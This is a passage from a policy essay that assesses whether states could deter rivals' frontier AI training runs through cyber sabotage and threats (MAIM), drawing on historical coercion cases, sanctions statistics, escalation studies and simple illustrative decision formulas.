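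American hackers had a larger role in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, but they mainly helped the bombers. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reports that General Dan Caine described US Cyber Command as one of the "first-movers" that prepared the way for later phases of the operation. Iranian internet traffic fell to about 4% of normal, according to MP-IDSA's *Cyber Operations in the Israel–US Conflict with Iran*, though it is hard to say who was responsible because Iran's government had imposed its own blackout. A few weeks before the war, Columbia SIPA quoted Erica Lonergan (formerly Borghard) as calling Iran and Venezuela "ideal use cases" for hacking in support of conventional forces. Hackers might similarly support a physical attack on a data center, but that would be brute force rather than coercion.

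### Sony and *The Interview*

The clearest known case of a state getting its way by hacking is North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures over *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un. North Korea threatened "merciless" retaliation in June, before the film's release. In November, hackers broke into Sony's network, disabled many of its computers and began publishing stolen emails and employees' personal data. In December they demanded that Sony not show the film, and threatened violence against cinemas that did. The big cinema chains backed out, and on December 17 Sony canceled the Christmas Day release.

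Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility, and President Obama said publicly that Sony had made a mistake. On December 23 Sony reversed its decision. The film opened in a limited number of cinemas on Christmas Day and was also available online.

Sony's concession lasted six days, but Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, thinks North Korea did better than many people realize. The attack changed how Sony released the film, reduced its audience, did $80 million in damage and led a top executive to step down. In return, North Korea faced new sanctions that were mostly symbolic. Sharp argues that such operations work both by harming the target and by destabilizing its leadership until giving in hurts less than holding out.

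The claim about the audience is less certain than the rest because it depends on how full cinemas would have been without the attack. About two million people watched the film online over the holiday weekend, and a generous estimate adds 1.2 million in cinemas, for a total of 3.2 million. A normal release on 2,000 screens, with 225 seats each and four showings a day, would have drawn 3.6 million over four days if the cinemas were half full, but only 2.9 million if they were 40% full, in which case the attack would have increased the audience.

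It is also unclear how much hacking contributed to the concession. The cinema chains withdrew after a threat of physical violence, which could have been made without any hacking. The break-in probably made that threat more frightening, because it showed that the people behind it were capable and hostile.

Sharp accepts the objection that Sony was only a company, but replies that the United States could just as easily be the strong state coercing a weak target. His reply has some force for AI, since companies build the frontier models and their employees might be as alarmed as Sony's were to see their private messages published. But North Korea wanted Sony to give up only one film, and Sony reversed that concession within a week, after the president objected. A government that saw its leading AI company as vital to national security would presumably intervene more forcefully.

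### Volt Typhoon

In 2023, American agencies exposed a group of Chinese hackers that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon. Nikita Shah's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, published by CSIS, identifies them as military hackers who broke into American military installations overseas. She writes that China can still disrupt critical American assets in a conflict. The Chinese government denies involvement.

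American intelligence agencies think China sees attacks on such systems as a means of coercion. *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) quotes their assessment that Beijing would "almost certainly consider" attacking American infrastructure if it thought war was imminent. The aim would be to deter American military action by hampering decisions, causing panic and interfering with the deployment of troops. Delaying the troops would help China even if the United States were not deterred, so access to these systems is also useful for brute force.

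If China meant Volt Typhoon as a warning, it chose a strange way to send it. Chinese hackers now often avoid detection by using legitimate tools already on the victim's systems, and a state has no reason to hide a warning so well. Beijing also did not say publicly what would trigger or prevent an attack.

The discovery still had some of the effects of a warning. China presumably lost some footholds, but Washington learned how widely China had broken in. According to Shah, the United States and its allies can't say with confidence which systems China holds at risk, so Washington can't be sure it has found everything. A coercer that wants to prove its ability without losing it does better with a partial discovery like this than by using up a single exploit.

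As Blagden's argument would suggest, American officials had little trouble guessing what China wanted. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. Most of the Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. If they were right, China was using the intrusions as a private threat while publicly denying them.

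No public evidence shows that any of this changed an American decision about Taiwan, though the real test would come in a crisis. Shah thinks that American "cyber deterrence" has failed to produce a lasting change in China's behavior in cyberspace.

A coercer could copy this approach by breaking into many of a rival's AI data centers, expecting the rival to find some of the intrusions, and denying everything. That might work as a standing warning against starting a dangerous project, but it would work badly as a demand to stop one, because the coercer can't attach a deadline to an intrusion it denies.

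### Sanctions and bombing often fail too

Lonergan and Poznansky think that both enthusiasts and skeptics expect too much of hacking, because coercion usually fails whatever tool a state uses. Obama's "red line" didn't deter Syria from using chemical weapons. Years of sanctions on North Korea achieved little. Germany's bombing of London in the Second World War failed, and the United States dropped millions of tons of bombs during the Vietnam War and still lost. Sanctions did help bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, but that took many countries and several years.

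The best-known count of how often sanctions work is by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, who credited them with at least partial success in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 cases and accepted only five as successes. He argued that force had settled the matter in 18 of them, that the target had never made the concession in eight, and that most of the other rejected cases didn't count as economic sanctions.

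| Tool | Successes on a generous count | Successes on a strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic sanctions, 1914–1990 | 40 of 115 (35%) | 5 of 115 (4%) |
| All cyber operations, 2000–2016 | 11 of 272 (4%) | None without other pressure |
| Cyber operations other than espionage | At most 11 of 124 (9%) | None without other pressure |

On the generous count, the success rate of sanctions was about four times that of cyber operations, even with espionage excluded. The strict counts are harder to compare. Cases where diplomats were also negotiating are excluded from the cyber count, but Pape didn't reject sanctions cases for that reason alone, and negotiations accompany most serious disputes. Sanctions also nearly always come with a demand, while many disruptive cyberattacks don't.

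Terrorism is another common comparison. *Cyber Strategy*, Comment Central's hostile review of the book that Valeriano, Jensen and Maness wrote from their data, mentions a 7% success rate for terrorism and criticizes the book for leaving out how controversial such rates are. That criticism is fair, since Pape cut the rate for sanctions from 35% to 4% without adding any cases. These numbers support Lonergan and Poznansky's claim that coercion is generally hard. They also suggest that hacking works less well than sanctions, though not by how much, and Lonergan and Poznansky call cyber "especially problematic".

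They also explain that leaders keep trying because hacking lets a government act without risking many lives or much escalation, and it may have no better option. But a target that understands this will take hacking as a sign that the coercer isn't willing to risk anything stronger. A state that threatened an AI project only with hacking would have this problem, however capable its hackers were.

### The threats that nobody records

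All these counts could be missing successful threats. If a threat deters, there is no attack to record, which is why Blagden warns that studies of observed cases will understate how much deterrence matters. If a government gives in to a private threat, both sides may keep quiet about it.

The error could be large. Suppose states privately make 100 cyber threats and 50 targets quietly give in. The states carry out 20 of the other threats, and one of those attacks wins a concession. Researchers who saw only the attacks would count one success in 20, or 5%, when the true success rate of the threats was 51%. If only two targets had quietly given in, with the same 20 attacks, researchers would still count 5%, but the true rate would be 3%.

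There is some reason to think the second version is closer to reality. Hodgson and colleagues found that states often make no distinct threat even when they are trying to coerce, and a target can't quietly give in to a demand it never received. Governments also like to take credit for victories, though they might not if doing so exposed their methods. Successes may be missing from the record on sanctions too, since a threat of sanctions may work and leave little trace. Missing cases therefore don't obviously spoil the comparison between cyber coercion and sanctions.

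Officials with access to classified information are more optimistic about cyber coercion than scholars are. *Minding the Gap?* (Lonergan 2025) is mainly about this disagreement. It finds that many American practitioners remain hopeful about cyber coercion and also tend to overestimate what adversaries could achieve with it, according to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026). The officials may know of successes that scholars don't. But they may also overrate cyber coercion in general, which would explain why they overestimate what adversaries could do with it.

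The absence of disasters doesn't prove that deterrence works. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* notes that Western states have suffered no catastrophic nationwide cyberattack, but that smaller attacks on their infrastructure continue and it is unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced them. Similarly, a decade without a bid for superintelligence wouldn't prove that MAIM had worked, because the technology might have been harder to build than people expected.

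### How far the record applies to AI training

The coercer's biggest obstacle is the size of the demand. North Korea wanted a studio to drop a film, and the United States wanted China to limit one kind of hacking. A state trying to stop frontier training would be asking a rival government to give up a technology that the rival may expect to decide the balance of power. No state is publicly known to have abandoned a program of that importance because a rival threatened to hack it, and Stuxnet, the best-known attack on such a program, came without an open demand.

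A frontier training run is a more favorable target for coercion than the websites and phones that hackers attacked in Ukraine. Those hackers were trying to influence people who were fighting with artillery, whereas a successful attack on a training run stops what the coercer objects to, at least for a time. A frontier run is also concentrated in a few sites, while the targets in most past campaigns were scattered. The dataset has no case of a rival repeatedly disabling a government's most important computing project, so it doesn't show how a government would respond.

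A state trying to stop an AI project may also care more about the outcome than past coercers did. States have often chosen hacking because the dispute wasn't worth a larger risk. A state that feared for its survival, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, would have reason to use sanctions, diplomacy and military threats alongside hacking. Past successes all involved such a combination, so they are better evidence about a broad campaign against an AI project than about a threat of hacking alone.

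A rough calculation shows how much these differences could change the chance of a concession. The 9% rate for operations other than espionage means odds of about 1 to 10. If the concentrated target and the higher stakes tripled those odds, the chance would be 23%. If the larger demand then cut the odds to a third of that level, the chance would return to 9%. With the larger demand alone, it would be 3%. Nobody knows the right multipliers, but a coercer would need to multiply the original odds by ten to have an even chance.

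These figures describe states that had already attacked, so they apply best to a coercer trying to stop a training run that has begun. They are much weaker evidence about whether a rival would start one, which is the decision MAIM's supporters most want to influence. To influence it, a state would need to make a clear threat before the project began, but past users of cyber coercion have mostly avoided making clear threats.

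## Retaliation, escalation and the will to act

A state that threatens to sabotage a training run has to be willing to do it, and the target can weaken that will by threatening to retaliate. The coercer must then decide whether stopping a model is worth risking a cyberattack on its own power companies, the loss of its own AI projects or, at worst, a war with a nuclear-armed state. If the target expects the coercer to back down, it can start the run no matter how good the coercer's hackers are.

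### Deterring the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney consider the risk of retaliation the biggest problem with the credibility of MAIM's threats. In their example, China wants to sabotage an American project. They read the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so China's leaders might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

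The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians or infrastructure. A devastating cyberattack could qualify, though the passage doesn't mention one. In the 2022 review that replaced it, the Biden administration called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of the weapons, but still wanted them to deter a narrow range of other high-consequence attacks. Under either wording, it is hard to imagine a president using nuclear weapons because sabotage delayed a model by two weeks. It is easier to imagine after a cyberattack that blacked out several states. The doctrine therefore discourages sabotage that spreads widely, but probably does little to protect the cooling plant of one data center.

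Threats of milder retaliation are more credible. The target could hack the coercer's data centers, impose sanctions or expel its companies. Wildeford and Delaney also describe a tougher strategy, in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes their progress hard for a rival to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination on red lines.

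A simple comparison shows what the coercer has to weigh. Leaving aside everything else it might gain or lose, an attack is worthwhile if

q × d × L > r × C

where q is the chance that the attack stops the project, d is the chance that the project would otherwise let the rival dominate, L is what the coercer would lose in that case, r is the chance of serious retaliation, and C is what the retaliation would cost. Suppose that L is 100 on an invented scale, q is 10% and r is 20%. An official who thinks d is 10% gets 1 on the left side, and should attack only if retaliation would cost less than 5. An official who thinks d is 80% gets 8, and should accept a cost of up to 40.

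A coercer's will to attack depends heavily on what its leaders believe about superintelligence, which the target can't observe directly. It also depends on whether the leaders expect the attack to work, because a failed attack can bring the same retaliation as a successful one.

A state with nuclear weapons has some reason to put d low. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, at least early on. A state can keep its nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. Swarms of tiny drones might block some missile launchers, but dozens of warheads could remain ready for use. A coercer that trusts its arsenal to protect it has less reason to risk retaliation by trying to stop a rival's project. The same paper still puts the probability of the first premise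 of AI deterrence at about 70%, partly on the grounds that China will probably become much more aware of what AI can do.

### Rivals with more and less to lose

The United States and China can each retaliate in kind, because each has AI projects that the other could sabotage. That doesn't necessarily stop them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, meaning that each side does best by sabotaging the other. Some invented payoffs, where higher is better, show how this can happen:

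| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A sabotages B** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by sabotaging B, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 2, though both would have had 3 if they had left each other alone.

Extra retaliation can change this. If every saboteur also suffered a penalty of 2, sabotage would leave a state worse off by 1 whatever the other side did, and both would stop. But the penalty works only if the victim identifies the saboteur. If the victim does so 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1, so sabotage is worthwhile again. The victim must also be willing to impose the penalty, so the problem of will applies to both sides.

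Root finds that preemptive strikes make the race more unstable. Root also extends the model to dangers that build up and threaten everyone, such as loss of control over AI, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

Retaliation in kind is a much weaker threat to a state with few AI projects of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, whose AI program is weak. They think such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something else, such as its power grid or its oil exports, and a fight that began over a training run would then spread to the rest of the economy. Russia's weak position in AI gives it more reason to sabotage an AI project, but it still has plenty to lose in such a fight.

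When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026, Iran had no comparable cloud industry for the United States to hit in return. But the two countries were already at war, so the strikes don't show whether an attack on a data center would start one.

### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to war

States have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025), Andrew Lohn writes that cyber conflict differs from other kinds partly because it escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated beyond it.

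In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe experiments that asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did similar damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they judged it as serious as an attack with other weapons. Kreps and Schneider suggest that the difference between hacking and bombing can act as a "firebreak" that keeps a conflict from escalating.

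Officials have behaved similarly in crisis games. Schneider studied six that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In five, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, and players who suffered large cyberattacks did not retaliate.

In a later study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to hacking, and some learned that they had an exploit against the enemy's. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that had an exploit tended to trust it too much, and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. If this carries over to AI, a coercer may be more dangerous when it is confident in its exploits than when it doubts them.

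Deaths could weaken the firebreak between cyber conflict and military force. In three games described in a think-tank study republished on the website The Republic of Agora (2025), players acted as an American cabinet after a deadly cyberattack. The researchers expected players to choose a strong military response only if many people died, and to be more cautious toward a near-peer rival such as China than toward Iran. The players agreed that recovery at home had to come first, but disagreed about whether the public needed to see sharp retaliation abroad. One player who wanted a visible response complained that if the government acted covertly or in cyberspace, "Nobody's gonna know about it." A leader who needs to reassure voters may therefore choose a physical response because people can see it.

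This evidence supports the view that a coercer could quietly corrupt a model without starting a war, but it is weaker support for the same claim about more destructive attacks. According to another page on The Republic of Agora, some people see cyberattacks as inherently de-escalatory because victims usually respond with another cyberattack, and the cycle is slow and deliberate. But victims may have shown restraint mostly because the damage was small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, mainly because expert hackers are scarce. If AI eases that shortage, as Sulmeyer expects, past restraint will be a less useful guide to how victims will respond.

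Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), argue that whether cyber capabilities are escalatory also depends on the circumstances, so optimists and pessimists are both right some of the time. In relatively peaceful periods, hacking can reduce tension by giving leaders an alternative to force. It can also spark a crisis or provoke a military response. When war seems close, the calming effect reverses (the "escalation inversion"), because each side fears a surprise attack and is tempted to strike early. A government that expected its rival to have superintelligence within months might feel that it was already in that position.

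### What may be different about AI projects

Higher stakes are the most obvious difference. In exercises that RAND calls "Day After AGI", participants play senior American officials who must advise on a crisis involving advanced AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players' belief in a first-mover advantage led them to recommend a more aggressive response. This fits the comparison above, in which raising d made an official willing to accept a much higher cost. (It is also possible that hawkish players were readier to believe in the advantage to begin with.)

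Officials who believe in that advantage would be more willing to sabotage a rival's project and to retaliate if their own were sabotaged. The belief therefore makes both the coercer's threat and the target's counterthreat more credible.

A frontier AI company, ordinary businesses and the military may also share a data center, or at least power lines and a cloud provider. If part of that system suddenly fails, the target's generals won't know at first whether the attacker wanted to stop a training run or to blind them before an invasion. The coercer could say it only wanted to stop the training run, but an attacker planning an invasion would have every reason to say the same.

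A target that finds an intruder in its networks before any attack also has to judge what the intruder intends. Ben Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), argues that states often break into one another's networks for defensive reasons, such as getting early warning of a threat. But the same access could support an attack, so the state that finds the intruder has to consider the worst case. It may respond with intrusions of its own, which alarm the other side. States also have to break in well before a crisis if they want the option of sabotage during one, so the absence of damage doesn't prove that an intruder is harmless.

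MAIM requires both spying and preparation for sabotage. An American company that found Chinese software hidden in its cluster could not easily tell whether it was meant for spying, sabotage or both.

Some of these intrusions already exist. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University writes that Chinese operatives have infiltrated the American power grid, which the new data centers depend on, and are embedding the means to disrupt it during a conflict. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which an American team defended ports and transport against a simulated Chinese cyber campaign. A three-day disruption could matter, partly because it would occupy American leaders with working out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. Sabotage of an AI cluster during a dispute over Taiwan would raise the same three possibilities.

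States can misread restraint as well. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a private crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A state that chose a mild cyberattack over a missile to look moderate could be misread in the same way.

These misunderstandings may be most likely before anyone has built AGI. Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody is sure how close AGI is. If so, faster development could improve stability by ending the uncertainty sooner. That seems plausible if both sides get AGI at about the same time, but if only one does, ending the uncertainty could convince the other that it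 must act immediately.

### What attackers gain and lose by hiding

A coercer can reduce the risk of retaliation by hiding its role in an attack. In the payoff table, a penalty of 2 deterred sabotage when the victim always identified the saboteur, but not when it did so only 40% of the time. Hiding also gives the victim's leaders an excuse to do nothing if they don't want a fight. But a victim that doesn't know who attacked it, or whether anyone did, can't tell whose demand to meet.

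Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is. A farmer may decide against planting in a flood plain even if they don't know which storm will cause the flood. Similarly, a government could decide that a superintelligence project isn't worth starting if several rivals might sabotage it.

That reply works well for a threat meant to keep a project from starting, if the target considers sabotage likely and damaging. It is much less useful for stopping a run that has begun, because the government would want to know that the attacks would end if it complied, and only the attacker could tell it that. The argument also partly works against the coercer, because a target that expects anonymous sabotage from several states whatever it does won't be much safer if it yields to one of them.

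A lack of attribution also doesn't reliably prevent retaliation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players had to recommend an American response to a cyber incident of unclear origin. To shape a response, they most needed to know who was responsible. Real leaders would want to know too, but they might not wait for proof. Only a few states could sabotage a frontier training run, and fewer would want to, so the victim would have a short list of suspects from the start.

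A short list of suspects makes a mistaken accusation more likely to be serious. If Russia sabotaged an American project during a dispute between Washington and Beijing, China would be the obvious suspect. Russia would delay the project and might see its two strongest rivals fight each other. A state with few AI projects of its own has more reason than most to try this, and it may not need to plant false evidence. Private hackers could cause similar confusion. Soon after the 2026 war with Iran began, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that more than 60 groups aligned with Iran had mobilized. A government can't easily prove that it wasn't involved with such a group.

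The coercer could try to get the benefits of both approaches by privately admitting an attack that it denies in public. The target's leaders would know whose demand to meet, and would face less public pressure to retaliate. The admission would have to reach them before they acted on their own suspicions, however, and they would have to believe it. A trusted channel would help, and AI was among the subjects planned for Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to the White House, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

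### When the hacking fails

Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS is the most prominent recent American discussion of whether to take such risks. Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers four phases of the race: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. In a passage quoted by Wilkins, he writes that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Evidence from surveys and games supports that cautious wording, at least for attacks that kill nobody. Stokes also notes that data centers are vulnerable to conventional bombs.

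Besides recommending an exercise on intervention, he has said that agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify it. He also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Theft could be an alternative to sabotage, since it would reduce China's lead without stopping its project, but China might not see much difference when it found the intruders.

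Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. He also thinks AGI is a less central goal for China's AI community than for Silicon Valley. Both judgments lower d, so they weaken the case for intervening at all. An exercise could still show officials how little they would know when they had to decide.

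The exercise should include what happens after a cyberattack fails. In the illustration of uncertain damage earlier, 90% of attacks cost the target 15 days or less. If a coercer responded to such a failure with missile strikes one time in four, the chance that a cyberattack would lead to missiles would be

0.90 × 0.25 ≈ 0.23

or nearly one in four, even though the coercer usually chose to stop. And its choice would be harder than it had been before the attack. The target would now be closing the ways in that the hackers had used, and might be moving the work to a better-protected site, so waiting would make both hacking and bombing less likely to succeed. A coercer that had publicly threatened worse would also have its reputation at stake.

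Iran's nuclear program is a partial precedent. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that American officials pursued Stuxnet partly to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. If that was the aim, the sabotage may have helped postpone air strikes, but it didn't remove the reason for them. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, about 15 years after Stuxnet. A state that believed a rival was months from superintelligence would have far less time to try alternatives to air strikes.

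If MAIM's published escalation ladder puts missiles after cyberattacks, the target can take a cyberattack as a warning that missiles may follow. It might disperse its chips, put its air defenses on alert, or attack the bases it expects the missiles to come from. The coercer might see those preparations and launch sooner. Schelling called this kind of spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side may strike because it expects the other to, even if both would rather not fight. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warn that, for similar reasons, MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," made worse by false alarms about a project's progress.

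Mazarr doubts that the threat of physical strikes is credible. He and his colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a threat against an entire AI industry, but a weaker one to a threat against a single training run, which may depend on a handful of sites. Even then, the coercer would have no good way to predict the response, because the United States and China have never fired missiles at each other's homeland.

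### The race and the threat as causes of war

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute much of this danger to the race for superintelligence. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that sabotages the attempt is defending itself. If states are rational and take no cooperative measures, they write, "escalation is unavoidable". Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call such sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reject that description and expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney point out that norms would have to change a lot, since governments now treat training an AI model as legitimate and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable.

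Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a frightened government might sabotage a rival without having heard of MAIM, but announcing the threat may still affect how the rival responds. Once a state has announced it, the target's engineers have more reason to suspect that state when they find a broken pump or an unfamiliar program, and their leaders have more reason to keep retaliation ready. But an announced escalation ladder could also prevent mistakes, as MAIM's proponents intend. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the target believes that the state making the threat will stop where it has promised to.

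Some proposals aim to reduce the danger by making sabotage less tempting. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress, and to back the pledge by dispersing and protecting their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War to propose a similar plan, in which a more resilient AI sector deters attacks because it can survive them. In the terms used above, resilience lowers q, so a coercer has less to gain from an attack but still risks retaliation.

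Under MAIM, however, such protection could itself provoke an attack. The risk depends largely on how quickly AI would change the balance of power. If the change is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a rival would not be very alarmed to see a state protect its data centers, because no single project would decide the rival's future. But if one project could produce a decisive lead within months, protecting the data centers would also protect that project, and the rival would have the most reason to attack while the state was still building its defenses.

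## When the target would stop: gains, losses and assurances

If a government under threat goes ahead with a training run, its rival may sabotage the run. If the government stops, it gives up whatever the model would have brought, and the rival may attack or overtake it anyway. A short calculation shows how likely successful sabotage must seem before stopping becomes the better choice, and many disputes over MAIM are about one of the terms in that calculation.

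### A rule for stopping

Suppose the target's leaders can measure everything on one scale. They need five numbers:

- q, how likely they think it is that the coercer will ruin the run. This is the chance that the coercer detects the run, times the chance that it then attacks, times the chance that the attack works.
- G, the gain from finishing the run, after paying for it.
- c, the sunk cost, meaning what they will have spent on the run and will lose if an attack ruins it.
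- P, any further punishment, such as an attack on their banks.
- A, what they expect to lose if they comply and the coercer attacks or overtakes them anyway.

Going ahead brings G with probability 1 − q and costs c + P with probability q. Stopping costs A. So the target does better by stopping when

−A > (1 − q)G − q(c + P)

which rearranges to

q > (G + A) / (G + c + P)

The numbers in this table are invented, with a gain ten times the cost of the run.

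| Situation | G | c | P | A | Target stops only if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage alone | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Sabotage plus punishment | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.48 |
| The same, but the target fears the result of complying | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.71 |

Suppose the target puts the chance of detection at 0.8, the chance of an attack at 0.7 and the chance that it works at 0.6. Their product is only 0.34, which is too low to make the target stop in any row of the table, even though each chance sounds fairly high. All three chances would have to be about 0.97 for the product to reach 0.91, and about 0.78 for it to reach even 0.48.

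If A is larger than c + P, the right-hand side is more than 1 and no threat can work, because the target would rather suffer the attack for certain than comply.

The calculation leaves out a lot. A real attack may delay a run without ruining it, and the target may have more choices than going ahead or stopping. Leaders may care about risk as well as averages. The formula also applies the punishment only when the sabotage works, though a coercer might well punish the target even if the sabotage failed. With the three chances above and A at zero, P has to be about 19 to make the target stop if punishment comes only with successful sabotage, but about 11 if it comes with every attack.

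The formula also leaves out the coercer's own choices. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AI race as a contest in which each player decides when to move, and compares it with a nuclear standoff. When both sides in a standoff can retaliate, a more destructive war makes each more reluctant to strike first, because waiting keeps them alive. In the AI race, waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect a player's decision. The same would be true in the formula here, since a government terrified of losing control of superintelligence would still gain no safety by stopping if it expected its rival to build it anyway.

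### Losing the program either way

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made an early objection to MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary from March 2025. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that the consequences of halting AI development would be "essentially the same" for a state as those of being attacked, because it loses the program in both cases. On that reasoning, a threatened state might as well try to continue.

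The first row of the table also shows this. Without punishment, the target risks only the cost of the run, so if the gain from finishing is ten times that cost, it should go ahead unless the chance of failure is above 0.91. The objection is weaker for less valuable projects. If the gain only equals the cost, the threshold falls to 0.5.

What the coercer demands also matters. A state that gives up one kind of training run keeps its chips, its engineers and its ordinary AI business, whereas an attack might destroy equipment that all of these need. The state could then lose much less by stopping than by being attacked. But if the coercer demands an end to frontier AI altogether, Rehman and colleagues are close to right.

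David Abecassis of MIRI goes further. He thinks that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that delay looks too weak to deter a state that hopes for world dominance or fears subjugation. The formula can show this too. If an attack takes away only a share f of the gain, the target stops when

q > (G + A) / (fG + c + P)

With f at 0.3 and no punishment, the right-hand side is 10/4, or 2.5, which is higher than any probability can be. Even if an attack were certain, the target would gain 6 by continuing (7 of its 10, minus the 1 it had wasted) and nothing by stopping. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, which he considers far more dangerous.

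How much a delay hurts depends on the race, however. If nearly all the gain goes to whoever finishes first, a six-month delay could make a state with a three-month lead lose almost all of that gain, so f would be close to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the first superintelligence could bring dominance, which helps them answer Abecassis. But the same belief makes complying more frightening. A state that expects the winner to dominate has a large A, because stopping might let its rival win. If A were 12 in the last row of the table, the threshold would be above 1.

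Abecassis acknowledges that attitudes to risk could favor deterrence. Leaders are often cautious, and a high chance of wasting a huge investment or starting a conflict might stop them even when the average outcome favors going ahead. But fear and ambition could push them to take risks they would normally refuse. He adds that neither government seems content with second place, so both might see stopping as a loss.

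### Steering a rival toward safer methods

Hendrycks and Khoja answer these objections with a lower standard for success. They argue that even if a threat doesn't stop a determined rival, it can raise the rival's costs, steer it toward safer methods and reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences if it expected the full series of responses they describe.

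The point about safer methods is better than it may sound. With q at 0.34 and no punishment, the average value of the forbidden run falls from 10 to

0.66 × 10 − 0.34 × 1 ≈ 6.3

The target still won't stop, because stopping gains it nothing. But it would switch to a permitted method worth more than 6.3 if it were confident the coercer would leave that method alone. If the coercer also threatened a punishment of 10, the forbidden run would be worth about 2.9, and a permitted method could be more attractive even with less than a third of the original gain. So a threat far too weak to end a project might still lead its developers to keep human researchers in charge instead of starting an intelligence recursion.

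A threat that forbids a faster method of AI development but permits a slower one can work only if the coercer can tell the two apart from outside, which is hard when companies automate their research gradually. The target also has to believe that it can use the slower method without losing the race. If its rival is using the faster one, the permitted method may be worth very little.

The claim about intentions is weaker, since a government that merely feared sabotage would protect its project too.

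### Stopping work that has begun

The leading AI companies already have large programs, so a demand to halt them is compellence, which often fails. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion by the political scientist Reid Pauly, gives estimates of 18%, 29% and 31% for the historical success rate of American threats. Stronger states in general got what they demanded only 36% of the time.

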